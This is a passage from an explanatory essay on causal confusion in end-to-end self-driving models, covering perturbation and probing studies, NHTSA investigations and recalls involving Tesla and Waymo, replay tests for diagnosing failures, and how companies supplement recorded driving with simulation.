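Other tests alter the traffic around the car. *Causal Agents* (2022), by Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo, used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short traffic scenes. Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that would influence a human driver. They marked doubtful cases too, and a road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average.

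The researchers deleted all the others and asked several networks to predict the Waymo car's path again. Their measure of error was minADE, the closest-path distance that Waymo's scaling study also used, here with six paths per network. In 43% of scenes the deletion made the prediction better. An average would have let these improvements cancel out the failures, so Roelofs and colleagues measured the size of the change in each scene, whatever its direction:

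average change = (1/n) Σ |error after deletion − error before|

The change was 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the network. The networks gave more weight to the relevant road users. Deleting all of these changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. But irrelevant road users are far more numerous, and deleting all of them had nearly as much effect (0.131 metres) as deleting all the relevant ones.

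Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. In a queue of five cars, for example, people were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead, although braking by the car at the front is a useful early warning. Other changes are harder to justify. After the deletion, one network predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road, which suggests it had used other vehicles to infer where the road went, even though its input included a map.

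Roelofs and colleagues also trained one network design on different shares of the dataset:

| Share of training data | Error before deletion (metres) | Average change after deletion (metres) | Change as a share of the error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

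With ten times the data, the error fell by about a quarter and the sensitivity to irrelevant road users fell by half, so more data did more than improve predictions in general. But a simple change in training reduced the sensitivity slightly more than doubling the data from 50% to 100% did. When the researchers hid stationary road users at random during training, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

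### Driving on an emptied road

These networks only predicted paths, but in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues tested networks that drove in simulation. They trained a behaviour-cloning network on between 100 and 80,000 scenes, drawn from about 90,000 scenes of the same Waymo dataset. The network has 1.4 million parameters and receives the road's shape, a goal and data about other vehicles, but no camera images. Because of the simulator's limits, they excluded every scene with a traffic light, so their results can't show whether a car would stay stopped at a green light.

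They then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 new scenes, in some runs until the car was alone. The car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although driving should be easier with fewer vehicles to hit or wait for. A network trained by reinforcement learning also did worse alone. The drop shrank as the training data grew.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks partly relied on other vehicles in a spurious way, perhaps because nearly all the training scenes contain traffic. A car that stays on the road by following traffic would have nothing to follow when the traffic disappears. Alternatively, an empty scene may be so unfamiliar that it disrupts the network more generally. The test doesn't separate these explanations, but a fleet's recordings should help with either problem, because they include plenty of empty roads at night.

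### Reading a network's predictions from the inside

Removing vehicles shows that they influence the driving, but not what the network represents about them, so Jeon and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to pick the square that another vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later. They trained a second set on the network's raw input. If the first set does better, the network has turned its input into something closer to a prediction.

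For predictions 1 second ahead, the advantage over raw input in F1 score grew from 0.020 to 0.070 as the training data grew from 100 to 10,000 scenes, and was 0.061 at 80,000. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The probes scored below 0.10 overall for other vehicles, but above 0.50 for the car's own future position.

More data made the network more selective. In networks trained on 10,000 or more scenes, the probes' advantage was greatest for vehicles that would be close to the car a second later, so the network had learned to filter out distant traffic. But it did not distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away.

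The same weakness appeared before crashes. The researchers compared the probes' signal for each square around the car with its average over whole drives. Four, three and two seconds before a collision, the signal near the car was weak and spread out. It rose clearly only in the last second (10 steps). At 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres in that time, which is roughly its stopping distance under full braking.

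This analysis covers only drives that ended in a crash, so it leaves out any drive in which the network represented a dangerous vehicle early and avoided it. The late signal in these crashes therefore doesn't prove that the network usually recognises danger late. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern in its much rarer crashes, so imitation may not be the cause.

Jeon and colleagues also changed the predictions inside the network. They took the pattern that a probe associated with a chosen future position and added it to the network's internal values for another vehicle. They then used a separate probe to read the car's own plan. In 43 scenes, they changed the prediction so that the car should change its plan, for example by making the other vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path, and the plan changed appropriately in 28. In another 16, they corrected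 a wrong prediction, and the plan improved in 8. These 36 successes in 59 cases are good evidence that the network's predictions of other vehicles affected its plan at least some of the time.

Across the 43 cases, the plan changed in 20 of the 23 that called for a different route and 4 of the 5 that called for slowing down, but only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up. In some of the failures, the researchers made the vehicles ahead move off faster, and the plan stayed in the same square. This resembles inertia, although they did not test for it. Each square is 12.5 metres wide, so a small increase in speed might not show. That can't be the whole explanation, because SMART, a larger-scale imitation model measured in the same way, sped up in 13 of 18 cases. The counts are small, and they describe the plan the probe decoded, not the path a car drove.

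### Tests on models that use cameras

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* and *Causal Agents* both use networks that receive a list of vehicles. A network that takes in images could rely on many more spurious cues, such as a shadow or a building. *CADET* (2026), from researchers at the carmaker Geely and a partner institute, audits SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes. On average, a road user that was a genuine cause influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant road user shifted the plan as much as a genuine cause did.

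That average is hard to reconcile with the claim in *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that such models "fundamentally learn statistical correlations instead of true causal relationships". SparseDrive mostly responds to the right road users, but the individual frames are still a safety concern, because a car that brakes hard for a parked van at one junction in a thousand could have an excellent average. *CADET* examines only one trained planner, so its ratio doesn't show whether more data would make these lapses rarer.

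Some newer driving models also write out a reason for each plan, such as "slowing for the pedestrian". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test of whether the stated reason is the real one. The researchers erase the named object from the camera images, run the model again and measure how far the plan moves. They compare that distance with how far the plan moves when they blank the cameras. If erasing the pedestrian moved the plan by 0.1 metres and blanking the cameras moved it by 2 metres, the pedestrian would account for little of the model's response to what it sees.

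The method is useful for detecting copying because it leaves the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car is already braking and the model still plans to brake after the pedestrian disappears from the images, the car's recent motion is a likely reason, whatever explanation the model writes.

Removal tests can also check a weaker kind of evidence, a network's "attention", which is the weight it gives to each part of a scene. Researchers often treat the parts with the most weight as the ones that matter to the network's decision. Cultrera and colleagues used these weights to study stalled cars. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses object removal as the standard for judging attention, by removing one object at a time from a CARLA scene and measuring how the driving changes. Holtz and colleagues went some way towards this when they hid the edges of their network's overhead view.

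### How far the decline might go

In both studies that varied the amount of training data, models relied less on irrelevant traffic as the data increased, but they still relied on it at the largest size tested. Those sizes are small by a company's standards. Jeon and colleagues used 80,000 scenes of 9 seconds each, or 200 hours in total, while Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours.

In Roelofs and colleagues' experiment, ten times the data cut the relative sensitivity by about a third, from 37% to 25%. The full public dataset holds about 1,000 hours if every scene counts in full. A rough extrapolation from there to Waymo's 447,000 hours, assuming the same rate of decline, would put the sensitivity at about 9%. Five data points from one network design can't establish that rate, and a larger network might do better. Some of the remaining 9% also wouldn't be causal confusion, since deleting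 most of the traffic creates unusual scenes and sometimes removes useful information. Still, the results suggest that more data reduces the problem but hasn't yet eliminated it.

The two studies are less informative about inertia and copying, because neither changed the car's speed or recent path while varying the training data. Reliance on those cues may decline more slowly as training data grows, because the car's motion predicts the driver's action about as well on new roads as on familiar ones.

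## Failures on public roads and what they can show

Cars on public roads meet far more situations than any of these tests include, and regulators investigate some of the failures. An investigator can usually establish what a car did, such as entering a junction on red, but finding out why is harder because a misread light, a map error or a spurious cue can each cause the same failure.

Most of the official evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency. The investigations and recalls discussed here concern Tesla and Waymo, not Wayve. This doesn't show that Wayve's software fails less often, because NHTSA would have little to investigate if Wayve had few cars on American roads.

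### Tesla: red lights, wrong lanes and poor visibility

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that the car failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully, or misread the light. In six more incidents, reported under a federal crash-reporting order, the car entered a junction on red and was involved in a crash. At least some of these cars had apparently come to a complete stop first.

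Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thinks the fault may be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the fault there, but NHTSA doesn't describe the change.

Other reports involve lanes. In 22 of them, the car allegedly entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. In 11, it allegedly went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints allege more than one of these failures.

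By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency also asked about violations at rail crossings. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* that in August 2026 a driver said FSD version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train.

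The investigation covers every version of FSD, so some of the cars may have been running versions before 12, which still relied on hand-written code for city streets. Their failures would be weak evidence of what an end-to-end network learns from fleet data. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version in each incident.

A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns sun glare, fog and dust and covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in crashes it identified from Tesla's responses, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Failure to detect the vehicle ahead can lead to a crash without any causal confusion.

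Such crashes could involve a second fault, though. The planner VAD relied heavily on the car's own speed when Li and colleagues blanked its cameras, and a car that does the same might not slow down when it enters fog. Engineers could test for this by replaying the foggy footage with a different input speed.

A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, which need no one at the wheel to supervise, speed in school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence consists of three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes mentioned, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Causal confusion might explain the speeding if the cars match the speed of surrounding traffic and ignore the school-zone sign. But many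 human drivers also speed, so the cars may be imitating them correctly, as with the rolling stop in Musk's demonstration.

### Waymo: school buses, floods and closed lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed the bus's extended stop arm while children were getting off. Waymo recalled its software in December. Waymo wrote the recall report, so the cause given there is the company's explanation, not a finding by NHTSA.

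According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and those cars moved off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

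If that explanation is right, a wrong prediction set off a feature that Waymo had designed, and the software gave that feature priority over waiting for the bus, so the main fault was not causal confusion.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, but it apparently didn't fully work. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

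The later incidents may have happened because the cars treated school buses like stopped delivery vans or city buses, which drivers normally go around. This would be causal confusion, because the cars would be responding to the fact that the bus was stationary instead of to its flashing lights and stop arm. Engineers could test for this by replaying the scene with the lights off and the stop arm folded, and checking whether the car's plan changed. However, human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so a model trained on their driving could have learned the violation from them.

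In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is the right response to most puddles. The car may have been unable to judge the water's depth, in which case its input lacked the cause that should have determined its action.

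Waymo's cars have also entered closed freeway lanes. In Phoenix in April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Bay Area cars did this because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. All thirteen cases happened on three days and involved cars with the same basic system, so they are weaker evidence of a widespread fault than thirteen independent failures would be.

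AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo updated the software in June, but eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways. Its motor-vehicle department also described a Waymo car that tried to get past a police cruiser holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In most recordings with a slow car ahead, the driver overtakes it.

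In several of these cases, the car did what would have been right in a more common version of the scene. Causal confusion would lead to this behaviour, but so would a failure to recognise the rare version.

The table gives the scope of the main cases. Vehicle counts for the recalls up to July 2026 and for Tesla's traffic violations come from NHTSA's documents. Counts for the later Waymo recalls come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the rest come from the other press reports named above.

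| Subject | Official action | Software | Vehicles | Events |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Tesla, red lights and wrong lanes | Investigation, October 2025 | All versions of FSD | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents at opening |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Investigation, October 2024, since upgraded | FSD Beta and Supervised | 3,203,754 | 9 incidents |
| Tesla robotaxis, school zones | Petition under review, October 2026 | Tesla's automated driving system | About 1,000 | 4 incidents |
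| Waymo, school buses | Recall, December 2025 | Fifth generation, 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November fix | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Waymo, school buses after the fix | Recall query, November 2026 | Software with the fix | 2,895 | Most reported incidents |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Recall, May 2026 | Fifth and sixth generations | 3,791 | 1 described |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks | Recall, July 2026 | Fifth generation | 3,871 | 13 described |
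| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Recall, November 2026 | Fifth and sixth generations | 4,488 | 11 |
| Waymo, police hand signals | Recall, November 2026 | Fifth and sixth generations | 4,488 | 1 crash described |

An open investigation or petition is not a finding that the software is defective.

### What would identify causal confusion

An investigator must first confirm that the software was driving. In June 2026, a Tesla struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) says only that the car was "reportedly" using driver assistance. In October, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,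 still hitting police cars*.

The investigator must then check whether the car could detect the real cause of the correct action. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in January 2026. Even a perfect model could not have detected her directly before she came into view. A failure to brake after that would need another explanation.

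If the software was driving and had the information it needed, engineers can apply Banayeeanzade and colleagues' definition to the incident by replaying the car's recorded input with only the suspected cue or only the real cause changed.

The cause of a failure matters for the fleet-data argument because each fault has a different remedy. A company can correct a map error at one junction without collecting more driving data. If the car failed to detect a vehicle, the company can improve the sensors or the vision network. Clips in which a spurious cue is misleading are the obvious remedy only if the car relied on that cue.

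### A car that stays at a green light

None of the cases above involves a car that stayed stopped when it should have gone. NHTSA's investigations usually begin with crashes, citations or complaints about dangerous driving, and a car that sits through a green light seldom causes any of these. Inertia could therefore be fairly common without appearing among such cases.

Suppose a robotaxi stays at a green light for 40 seconds, with the road ahead empty. The car may be doing exactly what its designers intended. A separate onboard check may have rejected its plan to move off, or it may be waiting for a human to advise it remotely. Most of these explanations would leave different traces in the car's log:

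| Explanation | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| The car misread the light | It classified the light as red or unknown |
| The map was wrong | The map linked the car's lane to another light |
| The car saw something in its way | It listed an obstacle or a road user with priority |
| An onboard check stopped it | The planner proposed moving off, and the check rejected the plan |
| It was waiting for remote help | It had sent a request, and it left soon after the reply |
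| Inertia | It read the light as green and found the road clear, but the planner proposed staying |

The last row makes inertia likely but doesn't prove it, because the planner might be responding to something missing from the log, such as a puddle or a shadow.

To settle the matter, engineers could replay the moment in four versions, with the light red or green and the car stationary or rolling slowly. They would have to alter the video as well as the speed reading. In this invented result, the figures show how far the car plans to travel in the next 3 seconds:

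| State of the car | Green light | Red light |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stationary | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Rolling at 1 m/s | 9 m | 7 m |

A car that used the light properly would plan to go in both green versions and to stop in both red ones. This car's plan depends mainly on its own motion. Changing the light alters the planned distance by 0.5 or 2 metres, while changing the speed alters it by 8.5 or 7 metres. A car moving at 1 metre per second would cover 3 metres over the period planned without accelerating, which justifies some of the effect of speed but not most of it.

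If the car had instead misread the green light as red, it would plan to stop in the rolling version too. Stopping in both versions would point to a fault in perception. Such faults probably caused most of the remaining stalls in Cultrera and colleagues' redesigned car.

The same replay could show whether more data had helped. A company could train one network on 10,000 hours of driving and an identical one on 100,000, then compare how much each network's plan depended on the light and on the car's own motion, without waiting for a car to block a real junction.

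### A car that leaves on red

The Teslas that apparently stopped fully and then drove off while the light was still red did not behave as inertia and copying predict, since both would have kept them stopped. If causal confusion was involved, these cars must have responded to another cue, plausibly movement in the next lane.

NHTSA doesn't describe the layout of the junction in Joppa, but suppose it has a left-turn lane that gets a green arrow before the through lane gets a green light. A Tesla is waiting to go straight. When the arrow turns green and the cars beside it pull away, the Tesla drives into the junction on red. It may have followed those cars, or it may have mistaken the arrow for its own light. Either fault would recur at the same junction, so the repeated incidents don't show which one caused them.

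NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information an investigator would need. For each incident involving a crash, it requested a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the system classified the traffic signals, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked what the system planned to do and whether the driver used the accelerator, since pressing it could have sent the car through the light.

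If the log shows that the car took its own light for green, a misread signal or a map error is the likely explanation. If the car read the light as red but planned to go anyway, causal confusion becomes more likely. Even then, the network's plan might have responded to the arrow while another part of the system correctly reported the red light. A replay could separate these possibilities:

| Replay, with the car's own light red | Car follows its neighbours | Car mistakes the arrow for its own light | Car uses its own light |
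|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours leave, arrow is green | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| Neighbours leave, arrow is hidden | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Neighbours stay, arrow is green | Stays | Goes | Stays |

If the map showed no traffic light for the car's lane, the car might go in all three versions. Correcting the map and replaying the original scene would show whether the map was the cause. Engineers should also erase an irrelevant object, such as a parked car, to check whether the network is reacting to the editing itself.

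The company would also need to check its recordings of the junction. If local drivers often set off before their own light changes, the network may have learned to do the same. Removing the neighbouring cars would then make less difference.

Outsiders may never see the logs. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the poor-visibility investigation were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

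A Waymo crash on 8 May 2026 raises a similar problem, but the company has said more about what happened. AutoSpies, citing Waymo's recall filing, reports that an officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report, probably on the same crash, that gives the location as Austin and the speed as 8 mph, with no reported injuries.

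The car may have failed to retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view, as it might with a red light hidden by a lorry. Or it may have gone because the junction was empty, whatever the officer was signalling. Replaying the scene with the officer visible throughout would help to distinguish these faults. If the car stayed, the problem was probably memory, but if it still went, it was giving the empty junction too much weight.

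Waymo finished installing a software update for this problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Storing hand signals for longer would fix the fault if the car no longer had the officer's signal in memory, but it would help much less if an empty junction could affect the car's decision more than an officer in plain view.

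### Why a falling failure rate doesn't settle the question

Supporters of fleet data can reply that the rate of failures matters more than any individual failure. Waymo says its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. If a company's cars fail less often per mile as its fleet grows, people are safer whatever the cause of the remaining failures.

NHTSA's documents support only a rough rate for one kind of Waymo failure, school-bus violations. The agency put the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, the fleet drove about 14.6 million miles in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November. It received the 12 school-bus citations in that period, about one for every 1.2 million miles. This isn't a crash rate, and it understates violations because the first known case brought no citation.

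The rate is also a poor measure of how well the cars handled school buses, because they drive most of their miles without meeting one that has stopped for children. If they met such a bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), they would have had about 1,460 encounters, and the 12 citations would amount to 0.8% of them. That sounds much worse than one citation per 1.2 million miles.

Calculating a failure rate from the Tesla complaints requires knowing how far the cars drove with FSD engaged. NHTSA has asked Tesla for that mileage by month. Tesla publishes its own safety figures, but a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, describes the company's statistics as apparently misleading and incomplete.

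Even a reliable fall in crashes wouldn't show that a network had stopped using spurious cues. The number of crashes that a cue causes per mile is the product of three quantities:

crashes per mile = misleading situations per mile × chance of following the cue × chance that doing so causes a crash

Causal confusion mainly concerns the middle quantity. A company can reduce the other two by avoiding certain roads or by braking better after a wrong decision. Waymo stopped driving on American freeways in November 2026 while it worked on the closed-lane problem. During the halt, its freeway incidents should fall to zero even if the network handles cones no better than before. Its interim remedy for flooding likewise keeps cars away from places and conditions where they might meet deep water on faster roads.

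An invented fleet shows how the total can fall while the share caused by wrong cues stays the same:

| Per million miles | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Situations in which the cue misleads | 10 | 5 |
| Times the car follows it | 2 | 1 |
| Crashes from following it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crashes from other causes | 4 | 2 |
| All crashes | 5 | 2.5 |
| Share of crashes from following the cue | 20% | 20% |

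The crash rate halves because the company avoids half of the situations in which the cue is misleading and better perception prevents half of the other crashes. The network is still as causally confused as before, since it follows the cue in one out of five misleading situations.

A company could measure how much its network relies on a cue by replaying the same set of situations where the cue is misleading with each new software version and counting the wrong decisions. If the network got 20 out of 100 wrong both before and after training on more fleet data, the extra data would not have reduced its reliance on the cue, however much the crash rate had fallen.

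## What the companies add to recorded driving

Waymo, Tesla and comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, supplement recordings of human drivers with simulators in which their models drive. Waymo's cars also carry a second system that can reject the model's plans. If cars running these models rarely show causal confusion, the recordings may be only part of the reason.

### Hiding the past in 2018

Waymo's researchers were already guarding against copying in 2018. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a planning network on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received an overhead picture of the road, the route, the traffic lights and other road users. A trail of dots marked the car's positions over the past 8 seconds.

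They warned that a network could "cheat" by extending the trail, for instance by stopping at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. So in half the training examples, they erased the trail and left only the dot for the car's current position. In those examples, the network had to predict the driver's next move from something else, such as the sign.

Erasing the trail should also weaken inertia, because a car that has stood still for 8 seconds leaves only one dot anyway. Of every 100 frames in the invented log, where every stop lasts 20 seconds, 12 would show a single dot, and the car would be stationary in all 12. Erasing half the trails raises the number to 56, and the car is moving in 40 of them, so a single dot becomes a poor reason to stay stopped. The researchers also removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time.

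A network could still copy the trail whenever it has one, so the researchers tested what the finished network relied on. They ran 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it responded to the sign, at least in simple scenes. But the researchers hid the trail half the time when training every version in the paper, so the results don't show how much hiding it contributed.

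### Inventing the mistakes that drivers don't make

The basic version, which used only imitation and the hidden trail, stopped at signs and red lights and kept to its lane. But when the researchers started it off-centre on the approach to a bend, it recovered in none of the 20 scenes. Its training data came from good drivers and had few examples of a car off-centre before a bend.

Bansal and colleagues therefore created synthetic examples from recorded paths. They shifted the car at the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the driver's original endpoint. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the researchers added penalties for both that the network could learn from. For half of the examples, they also removed the reward for matching the driver, leaving only the penalties and some supporting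 tasks to train the network.

The final version recovered in all 20 scenes. It hit a parked car in 10% of runs. The earlier versions hit the car about half the time, and the basic version sometimes stopped behind it and stayed there. The final version drove far better than the basic version, although its open-loop error was higher. It still occasionally got stuck when edging round an obstacle.

According to the paper's abstract, "30 million examples are still not enough" for imitation. Those examples came from 60 days of driving, or 1,440 hours, which is little by present standards. Waymo's later scaling study used about 310 times as much. The experiment can't show what imitation alone would have achieved with that much data, but recordings of good driving would still have included few cars pointing 60 degrees off course.

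### Adding rewards in 2022

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning. Using recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, they let a model drive in simulation while the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. The model received a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. Training maximised

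expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human driver's actions

where λ sets how much imitation counts. The recordings guide the model in familiar situations, and the penalties matter more where recordings are scarce.

They compared this method with behaviour cloning and with closed-loop imitation, in which the model drives in simulation and learns to make its driving hard to distinguish from a human's. Closed-loop imitation has no explicit penalty for crashing. A failure is a 10-second drive with a collision or a departure from the road:

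| Training scenes | Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | Behaviour cloning | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| All | Closed-loop imitation | 7.3% | 2.5% | 100% |
| All | Imitation plus rewards | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Hardest 10% | Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Hardest 10% | Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
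| Hardest 10% | Imitation plus rewards | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, training with rewards led to 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation, the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. But on the full range of scenes, closed-loop imitation did best. It had 43% fewer failures than behaviour cloning when both trained on all the recordings, which suggests that practice helps with ordinary driving even without a training signal that identifies crashes. The two networks also differed in some design details, so practice may not account for the whole gap.

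Selecting which recordings to train on also helped. Behaviour cloning did better on the hardest scenes when trained on 400,000 difficult segments than when trained on 6.4 million ordinary ones, which supports Tesla's policy of collecting instructive clips.

The reward used in these comparisons did not include progress, and the cars trained with it drove shorter distances. A car that stayed stopped at a green light could avoid every failure in the table. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress in a further test, the car went significantly further without becoming much less safe. So reinforcement learning may reduce inertia or make it worse, depending on what the designers reward.

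They argue that models trained this way are less vulnerable to spurious correlations because they can learn which actions lead to which outcomes. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing a cue and watching the car's response. Also, 15 of the 40 failures they inspected for the model trained with rewards came from a weakness in their simulator, where replayed vehicles ran into the car because they couldn't react to it.

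### Waymo's present system

Waymo now combines several of these ideas. In December 2025, it described three connected systems called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. For each, Waymo starts with a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student".

The teacher networks address the limited computing power in a car, because a small network can learn a good deal from a large one's outputs. Training on those outputs doesn't by itself remove spurious cues, since a student that imitates a teacher with inertia may learn the inertia too.

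The Simulator addresses covariate shift. The Driver acts in it and receives rewards or penalties, so it practices in situations its own mistakes create. In August 2026, Waymo said that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, unlike the replayed traffic in the 2022 experiments.

The Critic looks for bad driving, both in simulation and among the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week. When it flags an incident on the road, Waymo generates a better course of action and adds it to the Driver's training. This could provide corrections to the car's own mistakes, which human recordings lack. If a Waymo car sat through a green light, the company could correct that behavior, provided the Critic flagged the delay. Waymo says it judges how smoothly a car progresses as well as whether it is safe, but hasn't published how often the Critic catches needless waits.

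The validation layer is a separate AI-based system in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for expanding a driverless service, partly because a network that goes straight from images to steering is hard to understand. The layer could stop a car from following a neighbouring car through a red light. It is less likely to help with inertia, because waiting at a green light carries little immediate risk of a collision.

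This layer makes Waymo's safety record harder to interpret, because a car whose bad plan was overruled looks the same to an observer as a car that planned well. To find out whether training had reduced the network's causal confusion, Waymo would need to examine the rejected plans as well as the driving.

### Tesla's and Wayve's simulators

Tesla has built a neural network simulator that takes recent video and the car's next action, and generates what all eight cameras would see. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy said that any kind of driving is good enough to train it, because it has to learn how the world responds, not how to drive well. Recordings of driving too mediocre to imitate can therefore still be useful.

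Tesla's engineers use the simulator to check how a new network handles an old failure. They can also change one thing, such as making a vehicle cut across the Tesla's path, and keep the rest of the scene the same. A test for causal confusion needs this kind of editing. Elluswamy presented it as a way to test dangerous situations and gave no results for removing a cue that shouldn't matter.

In the same talk, he described reinforcement learning in the simulator as a possible use but didn't say that Tesla had trained its released software that way. By April 2026, the software had a reinforcement-learning stage, according to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). Tesla doesn't say in the notes what it rewards.

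Wayve has published work on both methods. *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which Lu and colleagues cite, used reinforcement learning to train a car to stay in its lane, and GAIA-1 is a learned model that generates driving video. Neither shows how Wayve trained the model it took to 90 cities.

### Why comma.ai trains in a learned simulator

The most openly described case is comma.ai, which collects driving data from its customers' cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models trained in two kinds of simulator. One shifts and redraws recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position. The other is a "world model", a network that generates the next images from the previous ones and the car's action. Each simulator produced models that could drive, though the field test covered only steering.

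The company's release post, *openpilot 0.11*, explains the later move to training entirely in the learned simulator. The redrawn images could represent only small changes in speed, so the driving model was trained on few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible pace. As a result, earlier versions didn't reliably choose reasonable speeds on the highway.

The company's test for this ordinary fault is close to a test for inertia, the tendency of a model that relies heavily on its current speed to keep that speed. Engineers start the car at different speeds on the same empty highway and check whether it settles at a suitable one. The company says the new model is much more confident at choosing an appropriate speed, and that users now prefer the mode in which the network controls speed. But the older versions had also practised in a simulator, so the comparison shows the value of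 a better simulator, not of adding one to recorded driving.

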